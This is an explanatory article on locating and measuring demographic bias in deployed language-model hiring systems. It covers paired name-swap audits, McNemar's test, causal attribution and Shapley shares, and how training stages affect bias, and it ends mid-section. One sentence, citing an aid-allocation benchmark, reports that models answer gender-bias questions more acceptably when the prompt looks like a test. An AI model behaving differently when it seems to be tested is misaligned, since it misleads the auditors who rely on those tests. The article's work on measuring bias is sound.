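# Where bias sits in deployed AI models: weights, prompts, retrieved documents and accumulated context

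## What a deployed model is made of and how its bias is measured

A large language model is a program that continues text, a word or part of a word at a time. Employers and lenders have begun to use such models to help decide who gets an interview or a loan, and the models may treat people differently by race, gender, age or some other attribute. When a recruiter asks a question, software usually adds instructions the recruiter never wrote, documents from a company database and notes from earlier sessions before passing it to the model. Unequal treatment can come from the model or any of these additions. The remedy depends on the source, since retraining the model will not remove a slanted hiring guideline from the database.

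### One request, from résumé to answer

A hypothetical company that hires warehouse supervisors has built a résumé screener on a model it rents from an AI developer. The company is the deployer, the organisation that builds a product or service on a model, often one that somebody else trained. A recruiter uploads a résumé and asks whether the applicant should get a phone interview.

The oldest part of the system is the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it turns input into output. The developer sets them in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word across a huge body of text, and in post-training, the developer trains it further to follow instructions and behave as intended. The weights then stay the same for every applicant and customer until the developer releases a new version.

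The weights are arranged in a stack of network layers, often several dozen. Text enters the first layer as lists of numbers, one for each word or piece of a word. Each layer uses its own weights to combine and transform the lists, then passes the results to the next. These intermediate lists, or vectors, are the model's activations. Unlike the weights, they change with the input, so the same résumé under two different names produces slightly different activations. Anyone who has the weights can record the activations, or change them partway through the stack and see how the answer changes.

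The next part is the system prompt, a set of standing instructions placed before the user's message. The developer and the deployer usually each write some of it. The developer may supply general rules of conduct, and the deployer adds its own instructions, such as to assess applicants for the supervisor post and prefer steady work histories. The software then runs retrieval, which fetches documents from a collection and adds them to the input. A smaller model called an embedder turns the request and each company document into a vector, and the software picks the documents whose vectors lie closest to the request's. Here it might fetch the job description, a hiring guideline and some write-ups of past hires. The last part is accumulated context, which consists of the earlier turns of the conversation and any notes the product stored from past sessions. For example, the recruiter may have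 turned down three people that morning for poor "fit", or a stored note may record a liking for graduates of certain colleges.

The résumé is the case file, the text about the person being judged. It is separate from the four sources of bias (weights, system prompt, retrieved documents and accumulated context) because it contains what the system is supposed to judge. It also contains the applicant's name. The software joins the résumé and the other text into one sequence, which the model processes to produce a "yes", a "no" or a score.

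| Part | Who controls it | Who can normally see it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The developer; also the deployer, if the weights are open to download | The developer, or anyone if they are open, though only as numbers |
| System prompt | The developer and the deployer, each for its own portion | Each author sees its own portion; the recruiter usually sees neither |
| Retrieved documents | Whoever writes to the collection; the deployer chooses the collection and the embedder | The deployer; the recruiter if the product displays them |
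| Accumulated context | The recruiter, through use; whoever runs the memory feature sets what it keeps | The recruiter, in part |
| Case file | The applicant | The applicant, the recruiter and the deployer |

No party in the table can see the whole system. *Position is Power* (Neumann, Zafar and colleagues, 2025) describes a chain in which the developer's instructions outrank the deployer's, which outrank the user's, and most parties see only what they wrote themselves. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* sets out a similar ranking, in which each instruction has a level of authority and neither deployers nor users can override the hard rules at the top.

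Publishing system prompts helps a little. Anthropic's *System prompts* page gives the core prompts for its own Claude apps, but its updates do not apply to the API, which deployers typically use to reach the model. The published text also isn't the whole prompt. In September 2026 the software developer Simon Willison asked Claude about an instruction missing from the published version. Claude's reply was that the instruction came from extra blocks, such as memory notes, that depend on which features are on. A model's account of its own prompt is weak evidence, and Neumann and colleagues warn against relying on it. But Anthropic's page also describes the published prompt as one version, used in some chats.

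The applicant, who has most at stake, sees the résumé and the result.

### What counts as bias

Bias here means a systematic difference in output that follows a demographic signal, meaning anything in the input that points to a group, such as a stated gender or a first name. Neumann and colleagues use a similar definition. Occasional inconsistent answers, which any model will produce, do not count as bias because they are not systematic.

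The definition leaves open whether the difference harms anyone, which some researchers would object to. *Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 146 papers on bias in language technology and found that many never explained which behaviour was harmful, to whom, or why. Blodgett and colleagues argue that calling something bias is always partly a moral judgement. That seems right, and the practical answer is to name the harm alongside the measurement.

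Bias can cause allocative or representational harm. Allocative harm occurs when a system hands out resources or opportunities unfairly, so that one group gets fewer interviews or loans. Representational harm occurs when a system portrays a group unfairly, by stereotyping, demeaning or ignoring its members. If the screener sent equal numbers of men and women to interview but kept summarising the men as "decisive" and the women as "supportive", the harm would be representational.

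Researchers have done little to test whether representational bias generally leads to allocational bias, although *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) calls the second a direct consequence of the first. Blodgett and colleagues found papers that justified measuring stereotypes by their imagined effect on résumé filtering, without measuring that effect. Thirty of the 146 papers they reviewed gave allocative harm as a motive, and only four proposed a way to measure or reduce it. *AgentFairBench* (2026), which tests what models do when they act on someone's behalf, is based on the suspicion that a model can be even-handed in its wording and still unequal in its decisions. An employer can therefore learn little about who will get interviews from a model's good score on a stereotype test.

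### The paired audit

The standard way to measure allocative bias predates language models. Labour economists had long known that Black and White workers fared differently, but employers see things about applicants that survey data leave out, so a gap in the data could reflect an unrecorded difference in skill. Some researchers responded by sending matched pairs of actors to real job interviews, but even carefully matched actors differed from each other, and they knew the purpose of the study.

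Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004), in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, used fictitious résumés instead of actors. They sent 4,870 résumés in response to more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements in Boston and Chicago, and randomly assigned each a name that was distinctively White or distinctively African-American in Massachusetts birth records. For most advertisements they sent four résumés, one stronger and one weaker under each kind of name. Résumés with White names received callbacks 9.65% of the time and those with African-American names 6.45%, a difference of 3.2 percentage points. Because the names were assigned at random, the name explains this difference. A stronger résumé also helped more under a White name, raising the callback rate from 8.5% to 10.8%, compared with 6.2% to 6.7% under an African-American name.

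The method has limits. It measures callbacks rather than job offers, some employers may not notice the names, and most African-Americans do not have names this distinctive. A name might suggest social class as well as race, although Bertrand and Mullainathan found little relation between callbacks and the typical education of mothers who chose each name.

*Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (Kline, Rose and Walters, 2022) repeated the exercise at far greater scale, sending about 84,000 applications to 108 very large firms. Employers contacted 25.1% of applicants with White names and 23.0% of those with Black names, a gap of 2.1 points. (Later work on language models sometimes cites a within-employer gap of 1.6 points.) The fifth of firms that discriminated most by race accounted for nearly half of the contacts Black applicants lost. Men and women did equally well overall,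 but only because some firms favoured men and others favoured women. Similarly, when many deployers use the same model, each with its own prompt and documents, the average bias across their products could be zero even if most of the products were biased.

In a paired audit, the auditor gives a model two case files that are identical except for a demographic signal and compares the decisions. This design is cleaner than those used with employers, who would notice the same résumé arriving under two names. Bertrand and Mullainathan therefore varied the résumés and relied on randomisation. A model can take the same file twice, provided the auditor clears the accumulated context in between. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, built 24,024 such pairs from about 6,000 real job postings, changed only the name within each pair, and had each model answer "yes" or "no" to a phone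 interview.

But it loses realism. *FairFund-Bench* (2026), an audit of how models distribute aid, reports that earlier audits reached contradictory conclusions about the same models. The contradictions could come from differences in the task, or in whether the model judged candidates singly or side by side. The paper also cites evidence that models give more acceptable answers to questions about gender bias when the prompt looks like a test.

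### The gap and McNemar's test

The gap is the difference, in percentage points, between two groups' rates of favourable decisions. Suppose an auditor submits 1,000 pairs to the screener. In 500 pairs both versions get an interview, and in 400 neither does. In 60 pairs only the version with a group A name gets an interview, and in 40 only the version with a group B name does. Group A's rate is 56% and group B's is 54%, so the gap is 2 points.

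Could that be luck? The 900 pairs with matching decisions cannot help answer this, since the name made no difference in them. All the evidence sits in the 100 discordant pairs, where the decisions differ. If names had no systematic effect, each discordant pair would be as likely to favour A as B, like a coin toss, and the question becomes whether 60 heads in 100 tosses is surprising. McNemar's test puts a number on it. With b pairs favouring A and c favouring B, the version Gao and colleagues use is

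χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

which here comes to (20 − 1)² / 100 = 3.61. To count as significant at the 5% level, meaning that chance alone would produce so large a value less than one time in twenty, the statistic has to reach 3.84. The result falls just short.

The "− 1" is a continuity correction, and it changes the result here. Without it the statistic is 400 / 100 = 4.00, which passes, so an auditor who chooses the version after seeing the data can largely choose the result. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, compared the two versions across 9,595 scenarios with no true difference and up to 100 pairs each. A test at the 5% level should raise a false alarm about 5% of the time. The corrected version averaged 1.9% and the uncorrected one 4.3%, so the correction makes real differences harder to detect. They advise against it and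 recommend the mid-p test, which for 60 against 40 gives a probability of about 0.046, just significant.

The choice hardly matters in large audits. Ten times as many pairs in the same proportions would leave the gap at 2 points but raise the corrected statistic to 39.6. A significant result means that the gap is probably real, not that it is large. Names can also matter when the gap is zero. If 300 pairs favoured A and 300 favoured B, there would be no gap, even though the decisions differed in 600 of 1,000 pairs. Some of those differences might be random variation between runs, which the auditor can check by submitting the same file twice under the same name.

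Many screeners produce a score instead of a yes or no, and the employer interviews the top few candidates. Comparing groups by their average score can then be badly misleading. Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2024), in *Do Prevalent Bias Metrics Capture Allocational Harms from LLMs?*, had ten open models score résumés and simulated the selection of the best candidates. The difference in average score between groups had a correlation of only 0.13 with the difference in who got selected. A measure based on how often a member of one group outscored a member of the other reached 0.86, partly because it depends on rank, as selection does. But most scores were also bunched together with a few extreme ones, and the average of such a distribution has little to do with who comes top. An audit should therefore measure the decision the employer will make.

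### Equal treatment and equal outcomes

A paired audit tests equal treatment, which means that two people with the same file get the same answer. Equal outcomes means that groups receive interviews or loans at similar rates. A system can satisfy either one and fail the other. Suppose the screener marks down anyone with a year out of work. Swapping the names changes nothing, so a paired audit finds no gap, but if more of the women in the applicant pool have taken a year off to raise children, fewer women will get interviews. A screener that added points to every woman's score until the rates matched would produce equal outcomes but fail the paired audit, because swapping the names would change the score.

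US employment law recognises both complaints. Kline and colleagues give two cases that the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission brought in 2019. In one, the commission accused a retail chain of telling a male applicant that it did not consider men for sales jobs, which is unequal treatment. In the other, the commission alleged that a trucking company's physical abilities test disproportionately screened out women, although the test was the same for everyone.

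A gap that favours either group fails equal treatment. Gao and colleagues make this point because several of the recent models they audited favoured Black-sounding names. Someone who thinks past disadvantage justifies this preference can defend it, but only as a departure from equal treatment for the sake of another goal.

Equal outcomes can be measured in several ways, which can conflict. The simplest measure compares the share of each group selected, and another compares only the qualified members of each group. Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026) explain in *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems* that the four-fifths rule, a long-standing US guideline, treats a selection procedure as suspect when the ratio of one group's selection rate to the highest group's rate is below 80%. The rule applies to real applicants, not fictitious ones, but the field experiments show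 that a ratio and a gap can give different impressions. Bertrand and Mullainathan's callback rates give a ratio of 0.67, well below the threshold. Kline and colleagues identified 23 individual firms as very probably discriminating against Black applicants, yet their callback rates give a ratio of 0.92, which would pass comfortably.

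## What it means to say where a bias comes from

A paired audit can show that the warehouse company's screener favours one group of applicants, but not which part of the screener to fix. "Where is the bias?" combines four questions: where the model learned it, where the system now stores it, what input triggers it, and where a change would remove it.

### Four questions in one

Suppose a model is pretrained on millions of pages that link certain first names with certain kinds of work, and its weights come to encode the association. When the model gets only a résumé and a short instruction, the association has no visible effect. When the system prompt also describes the company and its culture, applicants with one group's names start to get more interviews. An engineer then closes the gap by editing the activations as the model runs, without changing the weights or the prompt. In this case,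 the bias was learned in pretraining, stored in the weights, triggered by the company description and corrected in the activations. The example is hypothetical, but Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, observed the last two steps in real models, where adding company details produced a gap and editing the activations removed most of it.

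The part of a model that stores a behaviour is not necessarily the best place to repair it. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this with 652 facts stored in GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. They estimated which layers held each fact, then tried to overwrite the fact at various layers. Edits worked no better at the layers that seemed to hold the fact. At the layer where the standard editing method operates, the correlation between how strongly the layer seemed to hold a fact and how well the edit worked was slightly negative (−0.13).

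The reverse inference, from a successful edit to a location, fails too. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) studied truthfulness in a model with 1,024 attention heads, the components that carry information from one word to another. The best edit they could find to the 16 heads most associated with truthfulness worked about as well as fine-tuning the whole model. But edits to 16 randomly chosen heads were often just as good, and so were edits to five of the 24 single heads they tried. Neither paper is about demographic bias, though it would be surprising if bias were much easier to locate. An engineer who closes a gap by editing layer 20 has learned little about where the model stores the association, even though the repair works.

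### Replacing one source at a time

An auditor can test where a bias comes from by treating it as a question about causes. The auditor replaces one source with a neutral version, holds everything else fixed, and reruns the paired audit. If the gap changes, that source was a cause of it.

Lawyers call this a but-for test. The U.S. Supreme Court explained in *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), a case about sex discrimination at work, that the test means changing one thing at a time to see if the outcome changes, and that an event can have several but-for causes. A paired audit applies the test to the applicant's name, and locating a bias means also applying it to the parts of the system.

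In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) applied the same logic inside GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. After "The nurse said that", the model gave "she" a probability of 22.4% and "he" 3.1%. With "man" in place of "nurse", "she" fell to 2.4% and "he" rose to 31.5%. This change in the odds is the total effect of the swap. To measure how much of it passes through one component, Vig and colleagues kept "nurse" but set that component to the value it takes for "man". The resulting change is the indirect effect. To measure the direct effect, they changed the word but held the component at its original value. On a related test of pronouns, altering 10 of the 144 attention heads in the smallest standard GPT-2 matched the effect of altering all of them.

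Much depends on what "neutral" means, and each source has several candidates.

| Source | Possible neutral versions | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Random numbers; another developer's model; the same model after retraining or editing | Random weights cannot do the job, another model has biases of its own, and an edit may change more than the bias |
| System prompt | No prompt; a generic prompt; the same prompt without the company description | With no prompt the model falls back on its default behaviour, which may have a gap too |
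| Retrieved documents | No documents; documents picked at random; the same documents without references to groups | Removing documents also removes facts the decision needs |
| Accumulated context | A fresh session; another recruiter's history; the same history with the groups swapped | A swapped history may push the gap the other way |

An empty prompt used as a baseline is still an input, and the model will respond to it in some particular way. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) makes this point about any stand-in for a missing input. The same problem arises with activations. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) compares several ways to knock out a component, including setting its output to zero, to its average, to its value on some other input, or to whatever constant does the least damage. Zero is the simplest,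 but *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes that there is no reason to expect it to be neutral. When Karvonen and Marks zeroed the part of the activations that tracked race or gender, some models could no longer give a valid answer, so they set that part to the midpoint between the two groups instead.

Random weights have a similar drawback. Vig and colleagues measured a total effect of 112.3 in a trained GPT-2 and 0.12 in an untrained copy, which is good evidence that training creates the bias. This comparison does not help an employer, because a screener with random weights would produce gibberish. The sensible neutral version is usually one that somebody might use. A deployer deciding whether to drop the company description should compare the current prompt with the prompt that would replace it.

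### When two sources act together

Suppose the warehouse company audits its screener four times, with the original weights or an edited version, and with a plain prompt or the realistic one it uses in production. The invented gaps, in percentage points, are:

| | Plain prompt | Realistic prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Edited weights | 0 | 0 |
| Original weights | 1 | 9 |

The product in use has the original weights and the realistic prompt, so its gap is 9. Editing the weights reduces the gap to 0, so the weights seem responsible for 9 points. Replacing the prompt instead reduces it to 1, so the prompt seems responsible for 8. These add up to 17 points, although the gap is only 9.

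Building up from the neutral system gives the opposite error. The original weights add 1 point by themselves and the realistic prompt adds none, so the two account for only 1 point of the 9. The other 8 points are the interaction, the part of the gap that needs both sources:

9 − 1 − 0 + 0 = 8

Removing either source destroys the interaction, so counting by removal includes it twice, and counting by addition leaves it out.

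In real models, the effects of changing components separately don't always add up to the effect of changing them together. When Vig and colleagues changed GPT-2's neurons one by one, the effects summed to 4.0, compared with 112.3 when they changed all the neurons together. For attention heads, the sum and the joint effect differed by at most 11.3%. We therefore can't assume in advance whether effects will add up.

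The Shapley value, which the economist Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for dividing what a group produces among its members, gives shares that do add up. To calculate it, one removes the sources in every possible order, records how much the gap falls at each step, and averages the falls for each source. Here there are two orders. If the weights go first, the gap falls by 9 and then by 0. If the prompt goes first, it falls by 8 and then by 1.

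Weights: (9 + 1) / 2 = 5

Prompt: (0 + 8) / 2 = 4

The shares sum to 9. Each source's share is what it adds alone (1 for the weights, 0 for the prompt) plus half of the interaction. With all four sources, there would be 24 orders in which to add them, and the auditor would need 16 versions of the system to cover them all.

### What an engineer or a court can do with the split

Halving the interaction is a convention, and no measurement could show that the prompt actually supplied 4 of the 8 shared points. The biologist Richard Lewontin made this objection to dividing human traits between genes and environment in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (Lewontin, 2006; first published in 1974). In his example, if two people lay bricks, we can count the bricks each laid, but if one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, it is absurd to compare the volume of mortar with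 the volume of bricks.

The shares also depend on the choice of neutral version. If the auditor had picked a plain prompt that left a gap of 5 instead of 1 with the original weights, the weights' share would be (9 + 5) / 2 = 7 and the prompt's (0 + 4) / 2 = 2, although the product would be the same. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) argue in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* that the Shapley value can be set up in many ways, with very different results. They therefore see little use in its defenders' common argument that it is the only method that satisfies certain reasonable conditions.

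For an engineer, the table of four gaps is more useful than the split. It shows the gap that remains after each repair, which is 0 with edited weights and 1 with the plain prompt. The engineer can then weigh these results against each repair's drawbacks. Editing the weights may be impossible if the company rents the model, and the plain prompt may leave out things the screener needs to know. But the table doesn't cover prompts nobody has tried. Lewontin warned that any division of causes holds only for the mix of conditions in the sample, and deployers often rewrite their prompts.

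A court may have more use for shares of responsibility, because somebody has to pay. In the example, both the weights and the prompt pass the but-for test, so neither the developer nor the deployer could avoid liability by blaming the other. But the test can also fail to identify any cause. *Overdetermined Causation Cases, Contribution and the Shapley Value* (Ferey and Dehez, 2016) discusses the standard case, in which two careless people each start a fire, the fires merge, and a house burns down. Either fire alone would have destroyed the house, so under the but-for test neither person caused the damage.

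The same could happen in a hiring system. Suppose the original weights alone produce a gap of 9, a slanted guideline in the company database alone also produces 9, and the two together still produce 9. Replacing only one leaves the gap at 9, so an auditor who tested them one at a time would conclude that neither contributes to it. The Shapley value assigns 4.5 to each because it also counts the effect of replacing each one after the other has been replaced.

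Ferey and Dehez suggest using such shares when one wrongdoer has paid the victim in full and wants the others to contribute. An employer that had compensated a rejected applicant might seek a contribution from a developer, if the law and the contract allowed it. *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value* (Ferey and Dehez, 2016) shows that a weighted version of the Shapley value matches a two-step procedure in American legal guidance, which apportions damages by causation and then by responsibility. A developer that had warned its customers about company descriptions would have the same causal share as one that had not, but arguably less of the blame.

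### Hard cases

Suppose the warehouse company fine-tunes an open model by training it further on its own past hiring decisions. The weights are still one source, but two organisations have now shaped them, and the weights don't record who contributed what. The replacement test can still help if the auditor applies it to stages of training. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) fine-tuned two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, each on its own instruction data and on the other's. It then measured 32 cognitive biases, such as preferring a treatment with a "90% survival rate" to one with a "10% mortality rate". Models with the same pretraining had more similar biases than models with the same fine-tuning data. On a standard measure of how well a grouping fits, grouping by pretraining scored 0.104, grouping by fine-tuning data scored 0.028, and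 random grouping scored 0.014.

Itzhak and colleagues conclude that the biases come mainly from pretraining, though their figures also suggest that pretraining and fine-tuning interact. On one test of belief bias, the habit of judging an argument by whether its conclusion sounds true, both pretrained models scored close to zero (0.04 for OLMo and −0.03 for T5, on a scale from −1 to 1). After their original fine-tuning they scored −0.32 and 0.50, and most versions kept their direction when the fine-tuning datasets were swapped. So pretraining largely determined the bias's direction, but the bias became visible only after fine-tuning. Few of the 32 biases concern social groups, and biases about race or gender may behave differently.

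Bias is harder to locate when the model writes its own memory. Suppose the screener stores a note after each session, and one note reads "recruiter prefers applicants from settled neighbourhoods". If deleting the note closes the gap, accumulated context was a cause. But the same weights, with the same recruiter, may produce a similar note next week. And if the company switches to a better model but keeps the old notes, the gap may remain. Where the bias comes from therefore depends on the period the auditor has in mind. An auditor who only needs to know what to delete today can clear the memory and rerun the audit. Finding out whether the problem will return requires starting from an empty memory and letting the system run for some weeks.

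Bias can also come from the case file, which is separate from the four sources. If a former manager's reference undersells a woman's work, a screener that reads references will pass the unfairness on, even if its weights, prompt, retrieved documents and memory are neutral. A paired audit would miss this, since both versions of the file contain the same reference. To fix it, the employer would have to change what it collects or how much it relies on references.

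The but-for test also counts the case file as a cause in an audit that varies only applicants' names, because the names are in the file and deleting them all would close the gap. But the gap in such an audit is by definition the system's response to the name, so the unequal treatment comes from the system, and the file supplies only the signal it responds to. The reference, by contrast, contained the inequality before the system read it.

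### Is all bias in the weights?

One could object that dividing bias among four sources is confused, because all of it is in the weights. A system prompt or a stored note is only text and does nothing until the weights process it. Even an instruction to prefer men has an effect only because training produced a model that follows instructions. On this view, prompts, retrieved documents and accumulated context only bring out bias that is already in the weights.

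There is evidence that much of a model's bias comes from its weights. In *Bias after Prompting*, Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) kept the weights of four models fixed, varied the prompts, and measured how strongly each model linked 40 occupations with men or women. The pattern of bias across occupations barely changed, with correlations of at least 0.94 between the models' bias before and after prompting. Sivakumar and colleagues claim only a correlation, which can stay high while the size of the bias changes. In Llama 3 70B, for example, phrasing the task as a multiple-choice question cut the average bias from 22.0% to 9.9%.

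The objection is correct about the mechanism, but it is not much use because it attributes every output to the weights, fair decisions as well as unfair ones. If two companies rent the same model and one has a gap of 9 while the other has a gap of 1, the weights they share cannot explain the difference.

A bias that comes from the weights does not have to be repaired there. Lewontin pointed out that a trait can be entirely heritable in a population and still change completely with a simple change of environment, which is why some inborn disorders of metabolism are treatable. In a system with retrieval, Kim, Springer and colleagues (2025) offset a language model's bias towards men by biasing the embedder towards documents about women, as they report in *Mitigating Bias in RAG*.

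The objection is strongest when applied to responsibility. A deployer that writes an ordinary company description has done nothing obviously wrong, and it seems unfair to treat that description like an instruction to prefer men. Running the same prompt on several unrelated models can help tell the two apart. An instruction to prefer men should produce a gap in any model that follows it, while an ordinary description should do so only in models that have already learned the association. The test is imperfect because developers train on much of the same text, so their models may share the association.

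## Bias in the weights: pretraining and post-training

In pretraining, the training software keeps adjusting the weights to make the word that actually came next more probable. The penalty for each prediction is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct word. Suppose that in 100 sentences about a nurse, the next pronoun is "she" 90 times and "he" 10 times. If the model gives "she" a probability of p and "he" the rest, its average penalty is

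−0.9 log p − 0.1 log(1 − p)

which is lowest when p is 0.9. A model that considered both pronouns equally likely would pay about twice as much (0.69 against 0.33, using natural logarithms). Pretraining therefore rewards the model for learning the association, whether it comes from the make-up of the profession, a stereotype or the habits of the people who wrote the text.

Researchers noticed this bias well before chatbots, in word embeddings, which give each word a single fixed vector based on the words that appear near it. The title of Bolukbasi and colleagues' 2016 paper, *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, comes from an analogy that such vectors produced. *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, 2017) showed that embeddings reproduced associations psychologists had measured in people, such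 as a closer link to pleasant words for European-American names than for African-American names.

Large language models pick up stereotypes early in training. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 780 checkpoints, copies of a model saved at successive points in training. The study compared pairs of sentences, such as "Italy is known for being full of lazy people" and the same sentence with "diligent", and counted how often the key words occurred together in the training text. These counts were unrelated to which sentence a model assigned a higher probability before training, but were related from step 2,000 onwards, even after allowing for word frequency and sentence length. In OLMo 2 1B, a small open model from the Allen Institute for AI, the preference for stereotypes rose most steeply in the first 7% of pretraining, while the model was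 still learning basic language skills.

After pretraining, the Allen Institute post-trains its models in three main stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), it gets pairs of answers and learns to make the better one more probable relative to the worse. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, it trains on tasks whose answers software can check. Other developers use similar stages, but few publish the checkpoints in between.

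### Fourteen models, one prompt

The name-swapping audit by Gao and colleagues shows how much models can differ when given the same prompts. Each of 14 models, from eight developers, received the same system prompt, with instructions to act as an HR hiring manager and answer only "yes" or "no". The user message contained a job posting and one candidate's profile. There were no retrieved documents or earlier conversation. The models judged 24,024 pairs with a White and a Black name, and 13 of them also judged 48,048 pairs with a man's and a woman's name.

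In the table, a positive gap favours White or male names, and an asterisk marks gaps that remain significant after a correction for testing many models at once.

| Model | "Yes" rate in race test | Race gap (points) | Gender gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 91% | +2.12* | +1.92* |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 78% | −0.14 | +0.11 |
| GPT-oss-120b | 13% | −0.16 | −0.68* |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 52% | −0.16 | −0.53* |
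| Claude 3 Haiku | 25% | −0.35 | −5.80* |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 40% | −0.37 | −0.03 |
| Grok-4.1-fast | 58% | −0.40 | not tested |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48% | −0.61* | −1.85* |
| Gemma-4-31B | 53% | −0.67* | −0.18 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 46% | −0.70* | −0.41* |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 44% | −1.04* | −2.12* |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 49% | −1.04* | −0.63* |
| GLM-5.1 | 65% | −1.60* | −0.67* |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42% | −3.01* | −0.84* |

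GPT-3.5-turbo, the oldest model and the only one from 2023, is also the only one that significantly favoured White names. It accepted only the candidate with the White name in 953 pairs, and only the one with the Black name in 443. The acceptance rates differed by 2.12 percentage points, but because the model accepted nearly everyone, it rejected candidates with Black names roughly a quarter more often than those with White names. Llama-3.1-8B favoured Black names, accepting only the candidate with the Black name in 2,183 pairs and only the one with the White name in 1,460.

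The pattern for gender is similar. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men in 1,750 discordant pairs and women in 827, while most later models favoured women. Claude 3 Haiku had the largest gap in the audit, favouring women in 3,926 discordant pairs and men in 1,137. GPT-5.4-mini had no significant gap on either test.

All the models received the same prompt, so the reason one favoured White names and another Black names must lie in the models. But the audit can't show which part of their training is responsible, because pretraining data, post-training and often size all changed from one model to the next. The evidence for a change after 2023 also depends on a single older model. Gao and colleagues switched off reasoning in OpenAI's GPT-5 models, which might give different answers with it on.

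Gao and colleagues suspect that post-training causes the bias, partly because models that favour Black names also tend to favour women, which suggests a common cause. This is weak evidence because the correlation depends on one model. It is about 0.3 across the 13 models tested for both, but about −0.07 without GPT-3.5-turbo. Better evidence requires comparing the same model before and after post-training.

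### Before and after post-training

In *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) compared ten pretrained models with their post-trained versions. Each model chose between two résumés 70,800 times, across 177 occupations. The résumés differed in qualifications and stated the candidate's gender, race and disability status. Across all 20 post-trained models studied, women were 13% more likely to be chosen than otherwise identical men, or about 53 choices to 47. Black candidates had an 8% advantage over White candidates, and disabled candidates had a 6% disadvantage. In the ten matched pairs, post-training increased the advantages of women and Black candidates about fivefold and made the disability penalty two and a half times as large.

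Much of this amplification comes from models becoming more decisive about everything. The pretrained models chose almost at random and hardly responded to qualifications either. Post-training raised the weight on every qualification by between 235% and 352%, compared with 396% for being female, 413% for being Black and 152% for disability. By the paper's coefficients, being a woman had the same effect as about 0.27 extra years of work experience before post-training and 0.32 after, while a disability had the same effect as 0.37 fewer years before and 0.22 fewer after. The increases still matter to applicants, because an employer would use the post-trained model.

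With open checkpoints, researchers can compare bias across individual training stages. In *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026) followed Olmo-3-7B through all its published stages, mostly studying arbitrary preferences rather than social biases. They made each of 4,442 requests, such as "choose a random popular butterfly", 30 times, then put the same choice into 30 everyday situations, such as picking a butterfly for a birthday invitation. A request counted as biased if one answer made up more than 65% of the direct replies. The bias was deep if the model usually gave that answer in the everyday situations too, and shallow if it did not. After supervised fine-tuning, the model chose the monarch every time when asked directly and 93% of the time in the everyday situations, so this bias was deep. Its preference for 42 as a random number was shallow, falling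 from 73% of direct replies to 13% in the everyday situations.

Deep biases affected 9.8% of requests after pretraining and 12.6% after post-training, so they were largely in place before post-training began. Shallow biases grew from 8.0% to 38.9%, with the largest increase during supervised fine-tuning. If social biases behave in the same way, an auditor who tests a post-trained model with one prompt will find many biases that another wording would remove.

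*Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak, 2026) is the closest comparable study of social bias. The researchers asked the same four versions of Olmo-3-7B to write stories about a worker in one of 15 occupations, without specifying the worker's gender, and used a classifier to infer it from each story. Compared with the pretrained model, the odds that the worker was a woman were 2.31 times as high after supervised fine-tuning, 2.77 times after DPO and 3.14 times after the last stage. Women were more common in the model's stories than in the US workforce in all but the most male-dominated jobs. Occupation still had a far larger effect than training stage. The odds that the worker was a woman were more than a thousand times higher for a secretary than for a carpenter.

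The stage-by-stage rise is less certain than the overall shift because the confidence intervals for the three stages overlap, and the pretrained model, which can't follow instructions, got a differently worded prompt. Gadhia and colleagues looked for a cause in the fine-tuning data but found none. Female words were only 7.7% more common than male ones, and most mentions of the 15 occupations were linked to men.

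These results help explain why Yahia and colleagues reach a very different conclusion from Wang and colleagues. Yahia's group found that post-training only modestly changed preferences between stereotyped and counter-stereotyped sentences in three model families. For professions, the preference grew by 14.1% in OLMo 2 and shrank by 8.9% in Llama 3.2. They conclude that developers need to intervene during pretraining. But a model can keep its ranking of jobs from most male to most female while writing about more women in all of them, or favouring women in every hiring decision. Stereotype tests mostly detect the ranking, while paired audits detect the overall shift.

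The effect of a training stage depends on its data, so the stage's name is a poor guide to it. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) gives an example unrelated to race or gender. A preference for harmless options appeared at the DPO stage in the chat version of Olmo 3.1 32B, but not in a 32B reasoning version of Olmo 3 that also went through DPO. The chat version's training pairs ranked answers to users, while the reasoning version's ranked the quality of reasoning.

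### How much bias survives a prompt

Sivakumar and colleagues tested whether a deployer that can't change a model's weights could suppress its gender bias with a prompt. They found correlations of at least 0.94 between models' bias before and after prompting. The test used co-reference, the task of working out whom a pronoun refers to. In "The mechanic called the receptionist because she was late", "she" could be either person. The researchers measured how much more often a model picked each occupation when the pronoun was male than when it was female.

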